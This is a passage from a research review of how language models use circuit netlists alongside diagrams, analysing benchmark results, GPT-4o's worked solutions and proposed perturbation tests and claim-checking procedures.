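The wrong netlist is the most informative of the five, provided it describes a valid circuit with a different answer. In problem 46, for example, the experimenter would leave the diagram as it is and swap the two nodes on V1's line in the netlist. A solver would then get 3,249 watts if it followed the diagram and 81 if it followed the netlist. A solver that mistook the problem for the textbook circuit without V2 and with V1 reversed would get 676 whichever netlist it received. The experimenter can therefore tell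 from the number which circuit the solver analysed, which a mark of right or wrong would not show. A solver that pointed out the conflict would also have used the netlist, whatever number it gave.

Every version of the prompt should include the instructions for reading a netlist, so that their effect isn't confused with the netlist's. The question should include node names and component values, or a gain like the one on NetQ will be ambiguous again. A hundred different circuits would be much more useful than twenty circuits with five sets of values each. Each prompt also needs several runs.

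Researchers have already used parts of this design to check the quality of questions. Yang, An and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 textbook problems with diagrams and no netlists in *CircuitReason-1k*. They tried each question without its figure to find problems whose text reveals the circuit. They also showed a model the correct figure beside one from a similar problem and asked it which belonged to the question. They were testing whether the questions depended on the figures, not whether a particular solver did. The same checks would be easier with netlists, because a program can produce many wrong ones by swapping node names.

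### Removing the drawing instead

A few studies of amplifier design keep the netlist in the prompt and remove the drawing. What the drawing adds seems to depend on the task.

Ghosh, Harjani and Sapatnekar (2026), in *NEMESIS*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort an amplifier's transistors into functional groups, such as the pair that receives the input or the current mirrors that copy a current from one branch to another. With only the netlist, GPT-5.2 left one transistor out of its group, put another in the wrong group, and added a second amplifier stage that did not exist. It made none of these errors when it was also given the schematic. *NEMESIS* reports similar errors from the netlist alone on all five of its amplifiers but gives no error rate. The researchers' later test with GPT-5.5, in *NEMESIS2.0*, measured an error rate, and adding the schematic made just as clear a difference.

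Neither study tested the drawing alone, so their results don't show how much the netlist contributes when a model also has a drawing. The output had to name individual transistors and assign them to groups, and a model could get this right by recognising the shape of the amplifier in the drawing or by combining the drawing with the netlist.

A second amplifier project found that a drawing can also make results worse. In *VLM-CAD*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that chooses transistor sizes so that an amplifier meets its specifications. They ran it with Google's Gemma 4 31B, always gave the model the netlist, and varied its other inputs. The table shows the best of five trials, scored on missed specifications and power use combined. Lower scores are better.

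| Added to the netlist | Two-stage amplifier | Class-AB amplifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.24 | 0.318 |
| The schematic | 9.25 | 0.312 |
| The schematic, annotated, and a text description of its connections | 2.41 | 0.081 |

For the two-stage amplifier, the model did worse with the plain schematic than with no schematic. Pan and colleagues suggest that a dense, repetitive drawing may confuse the model. The improvement in the last row is more surprising, because a separate program produced the text description by tracing the wires in the schematic, so it largely repeats the netlist. The model may have found that format easier to read than a netlist, or the colour-coded annotation may have helped. With five trials per version, the improvement could also be due to chance.

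Another experiment by Pan and colleagues may help explain why drawings were so useful in *NEMESIS* and not here. They gave general-purpose models 122 schematics with a lot of visual noise. Gemini 3 Flash named the type of circuit correctly for 96% of them, but was much less accurate at reconstructing the connections. It averaged 0.66 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which corresponds to roughly 23 corrections per circuit. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.61. If this holds more widely, a drawing helps a model recognise the type of circuit, but a netlist is better for showing which terminals meet at which node. Correct equations depend on those connections, so a netlist could still help a model that names every circuit correctly.

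### Models from the second half of 2026

GPT-5.1, from late 2025, is the newest model in the comparisons that add a netlist to a diagram. Since then, models have become far better at answering questions from diagrams alone. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models on 50 questions by Behzad Razavi, an analog circuit designer and textbook author. The prompts included schematics where needed but no netlists. The best score rose from 28.8% among models available in May 2024 to 98.3% by November 2026, and ten models scored at least 90%.

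The leading model already does so well from the diagram that a netlist could raise its score on these questions by less than two points. Comparing its scores with and without netlists would therefore show almost no difference, whether or not it read them. The same applies to any benchmark on which models do this well from the diagram. Giving models a wrong netlist would still show whether they read it.

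Weaker models have more to gain from a netlist, and the questions they miss suggest where it might help. Some of Razavi's circuits look like standard ones but contain a different type of transistor. One resembles a cascode, a common arrangement of two stacked transistors, except that the lower one is a PMOS device instead of an NMOS device. Models averaged 23% on it, mostly because they analysed an ordinary cascode instead. A drawing shows the difference only in the direction of a small arrow and which terminal is connected to ground, while a netlist like CIRCUIT's would have the word PMOS on the transistor's line.

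Whether a netlist would be enough to correct a wrong answer depends on why the model went wrong. In about half of the wrong answers to the cascode question, the models never discussed the transistor types, and a netlist might have led them to do so. But another question shows a circuit that resembles an inverter, except that it has two NMOS transistors instead of one NMOS and one PMOS. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the failing models whose reasoning they could examine had correctly identified the types from the symbols but still called the circuit an inverter. A netlist would have given those models no new information.

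## What written solutions show, and how to check them against the netlist

A score records only whether the final number was right. A written solution also has to specify which components are in parallel, which currents meet at a node and which voltages add up around a loop, and each of these claims can be checked against the netlist. The solution therefore shows which circuit the model described, though not necessarily where it got that circuit from.

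### What two readers found

Skelic and colleagues had two team members read 905 of GPT-4o's solutions and record the errors. They sorted the errors into three main categories, which were mathematical errors, formatting errors, and reasoning errors, with the last covering everything else. Within reasoning errors, they separately counted topology errors (misunderstanding how components connect, or misidentifying a component) and direction errors (misunderstanding a component's orientation or a current's direction). The table shows the percentage of solutions with each type of error, and one solution could contain several types.

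| Type of error | Netlist, no worked example (395 solutions) | Netlist and worked example (395) | Questions that have no netlist, worked example (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 7.1 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Formatting | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning, all kinds | 58.5 | 61.8 | 34.8 |
| Topology | 36.2 | 39.2 | 16.5 |
| Direction | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Topology errors were about five times as common as mathematical errors. GPT-4o got the circuit's structure wrong in more than a third of its solutions, even though the prompt included a netlist that specified it. The model may have misread the netlist rather than ignored it.

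The last column can't be used to fairly measure the effect of netlists, because its questions are different and mostly easier. Nine of the 23 templates behind it also have no diagram, so there was less to misread.

Reading the netlist better would not have fixed every solution. Without the worked example, 231 solutions contained a reasoning error, and at least 72 of those had no topology or direction error.

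The readers also rejected some answers that the scoring program had accepted. Skelic and colleagues put these at about 5% of all the solutions graded, but most solutions were wrong, so they make up a larger share of the accepted answers. In the first column, the program accepted 168 answers and the readers accepted at most 144, so at least one in seven of the answers the program accepted came with a faulty solution.

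The table has no row for solutions that don't use the netlist, because the readers did not count them. Skelic and colleagues only remark on such solutions, once in their results and again in their discussion, as a possible reason why the worked example did not help more on questions with netlists. They also wrote in slides from December 2024 that netlists "weren't consistently referenced in responses". They give no rate in any of these places, so GPT-4o may have left the netlist out of a few solutions or most of them. All three remarks are also about whether the solutions mention the netlist, rather than whether GPT-4o used it.

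### Problem 121: no mention

The clearest example of such a solution is GPT-4o's answer to problem 121, in which a voltage source feeds a network of eight resistors and the task is to find the total current. GPT-4o combined resistors step by step, as in the five-resistor example. The table compares its groupings with and without the netlist. GPT-4o was not given the worked example in either case.

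| Part of the network | Without the netlist | With the netlist |
|---|---|---|
| One branch | R2 and R3 in parallel, then R4 in series | R2 and R4 in parallel, then R3 and R5 in series |
| Other branch | R7 and R8 in parallel, then R6 in series | R7 and R8 in parallel, then R6 in series |
| Whole network | The two branches in parallel, then R1 in series | The two branches in parallel, then R1 in series |
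| Current | 4.342778 A | 4.399751 A |

According to Skelic and colleagues, GPT-4o misunderstood the network both times. In the solution without the netlist, it combined R5 and R6 in parallel, never used the result, and then used R6 again by itself, so R5 had no effect on the answer. Anyone can spot this flaw without seeing the circuit.

The solution with the netlist contains no node names and doesn't refer to the netlist. Adding the worked example did not change this, although that example includes an explicit check of its connections against the netlist.

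Even so, the netlist may have had an effect. With it in the prompt, GPT-4o paired R2 with R4 instead of R3 and included R5. These changes could have come from the netlist, or GPT-4o might have produced them on a second run of the original prompt. *Thought Branches* argues that a prompt leads to a distribution of possible chains of thought, so a single one is not enough to work out what influenced the answer. With only one solution per prompt, we cannot tell whether GPT-4o ignored the netlist in problem 121 or used it badly without mentioning it.

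### Problem 46: a mention followed by errors

GPT-4o's solution to problem 46 names N1 to N4 as the nodes to solve for, then introduces a list with "From the netlist and the given values". But the list contains only the values of the six components, which all come from the question, since the netlist for this problem contains no values.

GPT-4o then wrote that N1 is at +80 V because it is connected to V1, N3 is at 0 V because it is connected to ground, and N4 is at −40 V because it is connected to V3. The correct voltages are −80, +40 and −114 V. V1 does connect to N1, so the first error is only in the polarity. But the netlist doesn't connect N4 to V3. The line for V3 lists N3 and ground, and N4 appears only on the lines for V2 and R3.

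The notation may have contributed to the confusion. GPT-4o used V3 for both the 40-volt source and the voltage at N3. One terminal of the source is at ground, which may have led GPT-4o to write that N3 is at 0 V.

Problem 47 is the same circuit with different values, and GPT-4o's solution repeats only some of these errors. It correctly describes N2 as the node where V2, R1 and R2 meet. It again gets the sign at N1 wrong, giving +20 V instead of −20 V. This time it assigns the 40 volts of V3 to N2 rather than N4. The error at N1 may reflect a consistent misunderstanding of polarity, while the placement of V3 looks more like guesswork, but two solutions are too few to be sure.

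In problem 179, GPT-4o said that current flows from N2 to ground and cited both the netlist and the diagram as evidence. The source actually drives current from ground to N2. Skelic and colleagues label this a "Failure with Netlists" in their slides. The prompt had explained the order of the nodes on a current source's line, so the model had the information to get the direction right.

### Problem 174: connections listed, answer right

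The paper's example of success is problem 174, a circuit with a current source U, a voltage source V and two resistors. The question asks for the current through R1. GPT-4o began by listing the nodes for each component. U (0.6 amperes) is between ground and N1, R1 (10 ohms) is between N1 and ground, R2 (20 ohms) is between N1 and N2, and V (30 volts) is between ground and N2. It then applied the current law at N1:

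0.6 = N1/10 + (N1 − 30)/20

This gives N1 = 14 V and a current of 1.4 amperes through R1, which is correct.

Without the netlist, GPT-4o misread this circuit twice. It confused the current directions when it had no worked example, and treated the two resistors as in series when it had one. These are the best evidence in Skelic and colleagues' published solutions that a netlist changed the result, although each prompt again has only one solution.

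GPT-4o's list leaves out which terminal of V is positive, but the equation correctly puts N2 at +30 V. A solver that always assumed the ungrounded terminal was positive would also get N2 right here and N1 wrong in problems 46 and 47, as GPT-4o did. So GPT-4o may have taken the connections from the netlist and ignored the order of the nodes on each source's line.

### Problem 199: a right answer beside a false statement

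The circuit in problem 199 contains an operational amplifier (op-amp) with two inputs. Part of its output feeds back to the inverting input, and with this feedback an ideal op-amp keeps both inputs at the same voltage. The other input connects to a 10-volt source through a 100-ohm resistor. No current flows into the input of an ideal op-amp, so there is no voltage drop across the resistor and both inputs are at 10 volts. The question asks for the current through R1, a 2-ohm resistor between the inverting input and ground, and the answer is 5 amperes.

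GPT-4o gave that answer, but it wrote that the resistor could be ignored because the input was at "virtual ground", meaning at 0 V without a direct connection to ground. This is true of a very common op-amp circuit, in which the non-inverting input is grounded, but it is false here, and a few lines later GPT-4o put the same input at 10 V. In problem 197, which has the same circuit, GPT-4o again gave the right final answer, but it wrote that two resistors acting as a voltage divider set the input voltage. That is also common in op-amp circuits but false in this one.

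Both statements look like descriptions of familiar op-amp circuits, and GPT-4o did not use either in its calculations. In problem 486, where GPT-4o also had the netlist, a familiar circuit did affect the answer. GPT-4o applied the standard formula for a common-source amplifier, a basic one-transistor stage, to a three-transistor circuit and got the wrong sign for the gain.

It is harder to tell which sentences mattered when the contradiction is less obvious. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this in solutions to mathematics problems. They cut each solution off after every step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, two sentences about whether the model had made an error looked equally important, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching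 the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The models did better than a simple baseline, but far worse than the measurements would have allowed. Training a model for the task helped a lot with solutions that ended in wrong answers and much less with correct ones. A sentence such as "We confirm this in the netlist" could therefore mark the point where a model corrected a connection or have no effect, and the wording may not show which.

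### A procedure for checking a solution

None of these studies describes a way to check a solution against a netlist claim by claim. The new procedure below combines their methods, but it has not yet been shown to be useful.

1. Look in the solution for node names that occur only in the netlist.
2. Turn each claim about series, parallel, loops or nodes into a statement about shared nodes, and test it against the netlist.
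3. Calculate the share of claims that hold.
4. Work out which circuit the equations do describe.
5. Compare the solutions with ones written without the netlist, over repeated runs.

Searching a written solution for node names takes seconds. The search finds N1 to N4 in the solution to problem 46, N1 and N2 in problem 174, and none in problem 121. Because it only detects mentions, it misses a model that uses the netlist without naming nodes in its solution, including one that uses it only in hidden reasoning beforehand. It also counts node names that the model merely copied from the worked example.

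### Testing the claims

Most claims in a solution to a circuit problem reduce to one of five tests.

| Claim | What has to be true of the netlist |
|---|---|
| A and B are in parallel | Their lines list the same two nodes |
| A and B are in series | They share exactly one node, and it appears on no other line |
| A, B and C form a loop | Each shares a node with the next and the last with the first, with no node visited twice |
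| A, B and C meet at a node | That node appears on their lines and on no others |
| A node is at a certain voltage | Solving the circuit in the netlist gives that voltage |

When a solution combines components, the checker has to combine them too before testing the next claim. In the five-resistor example, the series claim at N2 passes only after the checker replaces each parallel pair with a single resistor. If a solution combines the wrong resistors, later claims may refer to an equivalent resistor that doesn't exist in the real circuit. The checker should count those claims separately rather than mark them true or false.

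The worked example in CIRCUIT's prompt gives a shared node as the reason two parts of the circuit are in series, but doesn't show that nothing else connects there. The conclusion is correct for that circuit, but the same argument would wrongly put R1 and R2 in series in problem 46.

Equations can contain claims that the text around them does not state. In one of GPT-4o's solutions to problem 46 without the netlist, the equations use the same current, I1, for both R1 and R2. This amounts to a claim that R1 and R2 are in series, which fails the test.

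Software can do much of this work. The first four tests need only a short program that compares node names. For voltages, the Lcapy documentation page *Modules* describes a Python library that analyses circuits from netlists much like those in CIRCUIT and can give results as formulas. Turning sentences into testable claims is harder. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a general system in which a language model translates each step of a chain of thought into formal logic, and a solver then checks whether the step follows from what is already established. A mistranslation could make a true claim look false, so a person should check at least a sample of the translations.

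The solution to problem 46 is short enough to check by hand. Besides setting ground to 0 V, it makes six claims.

| GPT-4o's claim | What the netlist gives | Holds? |
|---|---|---|
| N1 is connected to V1 | N1 is on V1's line | Yes |
| N1 is at +80 V | The positive terminal of V1 is at ground, so N1 is at −80 V | No |
| N3 is connected to ground | N3 and ground are separate nodes with a 40-volt source between them | No |
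| N3 is at 0 V | +40 V | No |
| N4 is connected to V3 | N4 is only on the lines for V2 and R3 | No |
| N4 is at −40 V | −114 V | No |

One of the six claims is true. The third row is a judgement call, because GPT-4o's claim could mean that the source V3 is connected to ground, which is true. Under that reading, two of the six claims would be true, but it would still not justify putting N3 at 0 V.

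These tests can't show where a true claim came from. The model may have found the connection in the diagram or guessed it. In an example from *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors about the connections when it converted a diagram to text, but still solved the problem correctly. Chen and colleagues credit the wording of the question, which stated that two sources were in series with a resistor.

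The tests also depend on a correct netlist. In another of Chen and colleagues' problems, the solution matched a simulation because both were based on the same misreading of the diagram.

### What the share of true claims means

One true claim in six is a poor result, but a high share of true claims would need to be compared with guessing. In problem 46, nine of the fifteen pairs of components share a node, so a random claim that two components are directly connected would be right 60% of the time. Only three pairs are in series, so a random claim that two components are in series would be right 20% of the time.

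The share of claims that hold also depends on which claims a solution makes. One of GPT-4o's solutions to problem 46 without the netlist contains two loop equations. The right-hand loop has the correct components, but the left-hand loop leaves out V2, so half of the solution's loop claims hold. This doesn't mean the solution is better than the one with the netlist, because it makes fewer and different claims, and the loop test ignores the signs, which Skelic and colleagues found to be inconsistent.

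The claims are also not independent. In a case study in *TopoSizing* (2025), a language model read the netlist of a complex amplifier and misidentified the transistors around its output. It then assigned the wrong functions to transistors elsewhere in the circuit. Because one misreading can produce many false claims, a low share of correct claims may make the model's reading look worse than it was.

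Finally, the share of true claims counts every claim equally, although some matter much more than others. The false statement about virtual ground in problem 199 had no effect on the answer. In problem 46, a solver who got every connection right but reversed V1 could have a high share of true claims and still be far from the right answer. Reporting connections and directions separately would reveal such an error, as the categories in CIRCUIT's error analysis do to some extent.

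### Finding the circuit that the equations describe

A false claim shows that a solution departs from the netlist, but not what it describes instead. The equations often do. Without the netlist or the worked example, GPT-4o wrote these for the two loops in problem 46:

−V1 + I1 × R1 + I3 × R3 = 0

V2 + I2 × R2 − V3 − I3 × R3 = 0

The left-hand loop passes through R3 but not V2, so R3 must be alone in the middle branch. V2 appears only in the right-hand loop, so it has moved to the branch with R2 and V3. If the current through R1 splits between R2 and R3, the voltage across R3 is 54 V and its power is 729 W. The common textbook circuit also has a resistor alone in the middle branch. GPT-4o could have started from that circuit and placed the extra source where it seemed to fit, or it could have misread the diagram.

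The three voltages in the solution with the netlist would be correct for a different circuit, in which V1 is reversed, N3 is joined to ground, and V3 connects ground to N4. R3 would then absorb 400 watts. Confusion about the netlist is a more likely explanation than recall of a familiar problem, because this isn't an obvious textbook arrangement.

Several circuits can fit the same equations, especially when the solution does not define the direction of each current. If the equations contradict each other, no circuit fits. A model that misreads one line of a netlist may also end up with a textbook circuit by chance, and then a reader cannot tell from the equations alone whether the model misread the netlist or recalled the textbook circuit.

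### Comparing many solutions

The four earlier steps apply to one solution at a time, so they can't establish whether the netlist made a difference. That requires many solutions from each version of the prompt. In its experiment with hints, *Thought Branches* used 100 answers to each question with the hint and 100 without it, and counted a hint as effective only if it made the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more likely.

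The same design works for netlists if one compares claims instead of answers. For problem 121, one could count how often GPT-4o says R2 is in parallel with R4. If it did so in 15 of 20 solutions with the netlist and 3 of 20 without, the netlist almost certainly had an effect, even if no solution mentioned it. If the counts were 9 and 8, the difference between the two published solutions would probably be ordinary variation.

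Counting claims is more sensitive than counting right answers, because a netlist can change how the model groups components without making its final answer correct. But neither method reveals much when the model already gets the same connections from the diagram. Editing the netlist to conflict with the diagram avoids this problem.

### Correct connections and a wrong answer

Newer models seem to make fewer errors about connections, so checks that look only at connections will catch fewer errors. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 83 problems from an undergraduate course, with diagrams where needed and no netlists. It got 17 wrong. They attributed six failures to reversed sources, five to wrong current directions, five to errors in the analysis and only two to wrong connections, with one problem counted twice. GPT-4o's errors in CIRCUIT were mostly about topology, but CIRCUIT used different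 problems, and its readers counted errors in all solutions rather than the causes of wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues then had the model turn each diagram into a text description, with a separate check on the polarity of the sources, and solve the problem from that description. Of 66 descriptions, 64 were correct, but only 54 of the first solutions were, so at least ten solutions were wrong even though the description was right. Across all 83 problems, wrong current directions contributed to nine of the twelve remaining failures. When a solution disagrees with a correct netlist, the model may therefore have made a mistake while solving the problem rather than failed to read the netlist.

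A solution can also describe the circuit correctly and then report the wrong quantity. Yang and colleagues found this in CircuitReason-1k, their August 2026 benchmark of textbook problems with diagrams. In one problem, the task is to find the current down through a 2-ohm resistor in a shared branch. The correct answer is 3 amperes, but a model gave 1 ampere, an intermediate result. Yang and colleagues call this a failure of "topology-to-target binding", because the model did not connect its analysis of the circuit to the quantity in the question.

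The paper describes two other recurring failures. In one problem, a model left out a factor of one half and gave a power of 25 watts instead of 12.5. In another, which asked for three results, a model did not finish the last part. These observations, like the remarks about non-use in CIRCUIT, come from reading solutions, and the paper gives no rate for any of them.

The benchmark's scores give some support to the idea that models lose track during long solutions. All nine models that Yang and colleagues tested did worse on problems with long chains of dependent steps than on routine multi-step problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best overall score at 84.8%, scored 88.1% on the routine problems and 80.1% on the long ones. But four of the nine models did better on the long problems than on the shortest ones, so length can't be the only thing that makes a problem hard.

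The tests for series, parallel, loops and nodes would miss the 1-ampere answer if every connection in the solution was right, so a checker also has to confirm that the last line uses the component, terminals and direction specified in the question. In problem 46, a solver could find all four node voltages correctly and then use N2 instead of N4 to calculate the voltage across R3. Every earlier claim would pass, but the answer would be 14²/4 = 49 watts instead of 3,249.

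## Experiments that change the circuit or the stated conventions

A written solution can show which circuit a model described. To find out what that description depended on, an experimenter has to change part of the prompt and see whether the solution changes. This perturbation test can detect use of the netlist directly, whether or not the solution mentions it.

Such a test can show different things depending on what researchers change. In circuit problems, they have changed component values and source directions. Studies that changed connections mostly used other kinds of networks, such as networks of citations between papers.

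### Five sets of values

CIRCUIT includes a simple perturbation test, since each of its 102 templates comes with five sets of values. Skelic and colleagues count how many templates a model gets right for all five. In its best run, GPT-4o answered 48.0% of the 510 questions correctly but solved all five versions of only 27.5% of the templates.

GPT-4o got every version right for 28 templates, which account for 140 of its 245 correct answers. The other 105 came from templates where it got at least one version wrong, even though the diagram, the wording and any netlist were the same each time. In slides about the benchmark, Skelic (2024) describes this as inconsistency. GPT-4o may have read the same circuit differently on different runs, or it may have read it correctly and then miscalculated.

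Skelic and colleagues argue that getting all five answers right "strongly suggests an understanding of the topology". This is reasonable if it means the model had the right circuit, since a wrong circuit will rarely give the right number five times. But the connections are the same in all five versions, so we can't tell from the score where the model got them. A model could solve every version without the netlist if it took the circuit from the diagram or had memorized the equations for problem 46 from the MIT course.

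The scores for GPT-4 Turbo are more suggestive. When the prompt included a worked example, adding netlists lowered its overall accuracy from 39.2% to 38.2%. But the share of templates with five right answers rose from 15.7% to 22.6%, while the share with at least three fell from 40.2% to 34.3%. Its answers to the same template became more alike, as expected if it had started reading the circuit from a netlist that never changed. However, the rise is only seven templates and could be due to chance.

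### Required directions and signs

Ravishankara (2026), in *CircuChain*, changed the sources as well as the values, and told the models which sign rules to follow. Signs in circuit analysis are partly a matter of choice because the solver picks a positive direction for each current before starting. A negative answer means the current flows the other way. One common method uses mesh currents, imaginary currents that each circulate around one loop. CircuChain's instructions define these as clockwise unless a problem specifies otherwise.

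The benchmark has 50 problems based on five circuit layouts. Models solve each problem twice, once with Kirchhoff's voltage law and once with his current law, which makes 100 tasks. A task typically asks for three mesh currents and two node voltages, and every value must be correct.

About half of the problems are traps. They use the same five layouts, but Ravishankara chose the values and source directions so that the correct answer looks odd to someone used to textbook problems. For example, a current that is usually positive might be negative.

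GPT-5 then sorted the failures of all five models by cause. Convention errors are answers with the right magnitude but the wrong sign, or solutions that apply the wrong Kirchhoff law. The other category covers wrong equations, wrong arithmetic, invented components, and unfinished work. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Correct | Convention errors | Other errors | Correct on ordinary tasks | Correct on traps |
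|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 34 | 0 | 69.2 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65 | 7 | 28 | 61.5 | 68.8 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 31 | 12 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 89 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3 | 1 | 96 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Ravishankara suggests that models learn strong habits for setting up solutions, which can override the prompt's instructions. On this reading, GPT-5 understood the physics in all 100 tasks and failed 34 because it did not follow the rules. Ravishankara presents this explanation as plausible, not proven.

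The scores on ordinary tasks and traps give little support to the idea that habits cause the convention errors. If they did, most of these errors should occur on traps, where the habit leads to the wrong answer. GPT-5 failed 16 of the 52 ordinary tasks and 18 of the 48 traps. All 34 failures count as convention errors, so nearly half of these errors occurred on problems that were supposed to suit its habits. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on the traps than on the ordinary tasks. Neither gap is good evidence of a real difference, because the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 percentage points for both models. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's overall score is also wide, from 56.3% to 74.5%.

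GPT-5's errors were concentrated in certain layouts. It solved all 20 tasks on ladder circuits but only 6 of 20 on a network with two loops, two opposing sources and a shared branch. The rule about clockwise currents was the same for both, so if GPT-5 generally ignored the rule, it should have made errors on the ladders too. The wording of the two-loop problems may have caused the errors.

The word "clockwise" may be ambiguous because it describes a drawing rather than a circuit. In a single loop with a 5-volt source and a 100-ohm resistor, current flows clockwise if the source is on the left with its positive terminal at the top, so the clockwise mesh current is +0.05 amperes. If the source is on the right, the same current flows anticlockwise, and the clockwise mesh current is −0.05 amperes. Both drawings have the same netlist. CircuChain gives models no drawings, so both signs are defensible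 unless the text of a problem describes the layout.

Clear wording may not eliminate such errors. Yang and colleagues rewrote their textbook questions to state the direction of each requested quantity and provided the diagrams, but still found mistakes with physical conventions.

The error labels are uncertain too. GPT-5 labelled its own failures and attributed none of them to physics or arithmetic. To check the labels, Ravishankara had Claude 3.5 Sonnet relabel a random sample of 50 failures. The two models agreed on the broad category 80% of the time, a kappa of 0.57 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the five detailed labels, kappa was 0.53. The five models had 299 failures in total, mostly from the two weakest, so a random sample of 50 would contain only about six of GPT-5's.

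CircuChain also never changes the stated conventions. A more direct test would keep the circuit fixed and tell the model to define the mesh currents as anticlockwise instead of clockwise. A model that followed the instructions would give the same mesh currents with opposite signs, while one that kept using clockwise currents would give the same answers as before. Ravishankara leaves tests of this kind to future work.

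*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar experiment with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one variation, the knaves told the truth and the knights lied. The puzzles remained valid and unambiguous, but models made many mistakes. This supports the idea that a habit can override a stated rule, but does not show how often this happens with circuits.

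*Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a small study of digital circuits, found something similar. Three models answered ten questions about components such as counters and frequency dividers. They often recognised the general type of circuit and described its standard behaviour, even when the schematic in the question differed. All three models were right on two questions about a widely taught design. But the study did not compare a standard circuit with an altered version of the same one, so the questions the models got wrong may simply have been harder.

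It is also unclear whether the models in CircuChain were given netlists. Ravishankara refers to "text-only netlist descriptions", but the only published part of the prompt is a list of general rules. The released files list the problems separately from the netlists, which a simulator used to calculate the correct answers. The models may instead have received descriptions in ordinary prose.

In either case, the trap results are modest evidence that the better models use the circuit description. Some traps reverse a source, and the models had no diagram, so they could learn its direction only from the text. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 33 of the 48 trap tasks, which it could hardly have done by assuming the usual directions. The results aren't evidence that models use the connections in the description, because these are the same in every problem with a given layout.

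### Networks of papers

Researchers did change connections in earlier work on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes and the links between them. Circuits and sets of papers linked by citations can both be treated as graphs.

In *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts in Text-Attributed Graphs*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7B to assign papers to subject categories. Both models are very weak by current standards. The prompt contained the text of the paper, the titles of papers linked to it, and sometimes the titles of papers linked to those.

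Huang and colleagues deleted the words that explained how the papers were linked, leaving a plain list of titles. Across five prompt formats, GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.8 percentage points. In another experiment, they kept the explanation but rearranged the links at random, and the language models' accuracy fell by an average of 0.25 points. Graph neural networks, which pass information along the links, lost 5.55 points. The researchers concluded that language models treat such prompts "more as contextual paragraphs" than as graphs.

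Accuracy depended somewhat on the links, though the average doesn't show it. Two of the three rearrangements changed only how the second ring was attached. The third rearrangement put the directly linked papers in a chain, and LLaMA-2-7B lost 3.9 points on one collection of papers and 6.3 on another, but gained 1.9 on the third collection. The plain list of titles also contained some information about the links, because it included only linked papers. When the researchers removed neighbouring papers with the same subject as the target, accuracy fell.

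Two studies from 2025 repeated this kind of test with models given further training on graph tasks. In *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) scrambled the links to four degrees. The effect on accuracy varied by dataset, although their introduction says random shuffling had "almost no effect". On two of the four datasets, the two mildest degrees of scrambling changed accuracy by less than half a point. On a third, made up of Amazon products, even the mildest degree lowered accuracy from 44.9% to 39.8%. On the fourth, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 62.9% when nodes moved between the first and second rings.

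Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, found that explicit structure could be harmful. Across six datasets, a model averaged 69.5% with a template that encoded the links and 75.3% with only the text of the node it had to classify. They also tested molecules, which are more like circuits because their properties depend on how the atoms are joined. On two of three datasets, a system that ignored the bonds did about as well as systems that used them. On the third, it scored 54.6%, while the best system that used the bonds scored 60.3%. A preliminary test with a small reasoning model showed no clear benefit from structure.

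These results don't carry over easily to circuits. A paper's title often reveals its subject, so a model can classify the paper well without the citation links. A component value such as "R1 = 3 ohms" doesn't show what R1 connects to. Circuits with the same components and values can have different answers if their connections differ, and a model that treated a netlist as a paragraph of names would have to guess the connections or find them elsewhere.

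### Tasks that depend on the connections

Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, used graph problems that are closer to circuits in this respect, such as finding the shortest path between two nodes. The nodes are labeled only with numbers, so their names don't help the model. On 49 such tasks, the largest model tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, averaged 88% in three of the four text formats. That would be very hard to achieve without using the connections.

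The researchers then renumbered the nodes at random, which leaves the graph unchanged. Larger models were generally steadier in these experiments, but small models trained on graph problems lost accuracy on some tasks. In one of these tasks, the nodes fall into two groups. The first group always had the lowest numbers in the original problems, so a model could guess the groups without looking at the links. The resistor numbering in CIRCUIT's worked example allows a similar shortcut.

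The order of the links also mattered. When Herbst and colleagues shuffled the list, performance again fell most for the specially trained models. The researchers suggest that a sorted list helps because it puts all of a node's links next to each other, which a netlist usually doesn't do.

A third study shows that the results of such tests are easy to misread. In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B two graphs and asked whether the graphs had the same structure. When the second graph was a renumbered copy of the first, the models answered correctly in 0% to 39.2% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. When the graphs had different structures, the models answered correctly at least 91.5% of the time.

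The models may have answered "different" because they preferred that answer, not because the renumbering confused them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out because they never showed a model two identical copies. If Gemini had called those different too, the renumbering would not explain its answers. The prompts also didn't ask for reasoning, and reasoning greatly improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's judgements of the same kind in NetlistBench.

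### A direct test for netlists

No published study appears to have edited the connections in a netlist and measured whether a model's answer to a circuit problem changed. NetlistBench, by Ma and colleagues, comes closest, but its questions are about the netlists themselves. It also queried each model only once per case, so its results don't measure how much answers vary between runs.

The test could start with a very small circuit. Suppose the question asks for the current supplied by V1, and gives V1 = 18 V, R1 = 3 ohms and R2 = 6 ohms. There is no diagram, and the wording does not say how the resistors are arranged. The netlist is

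```
V1 N1 0
R1 N1 N2
R2 N2 0
```
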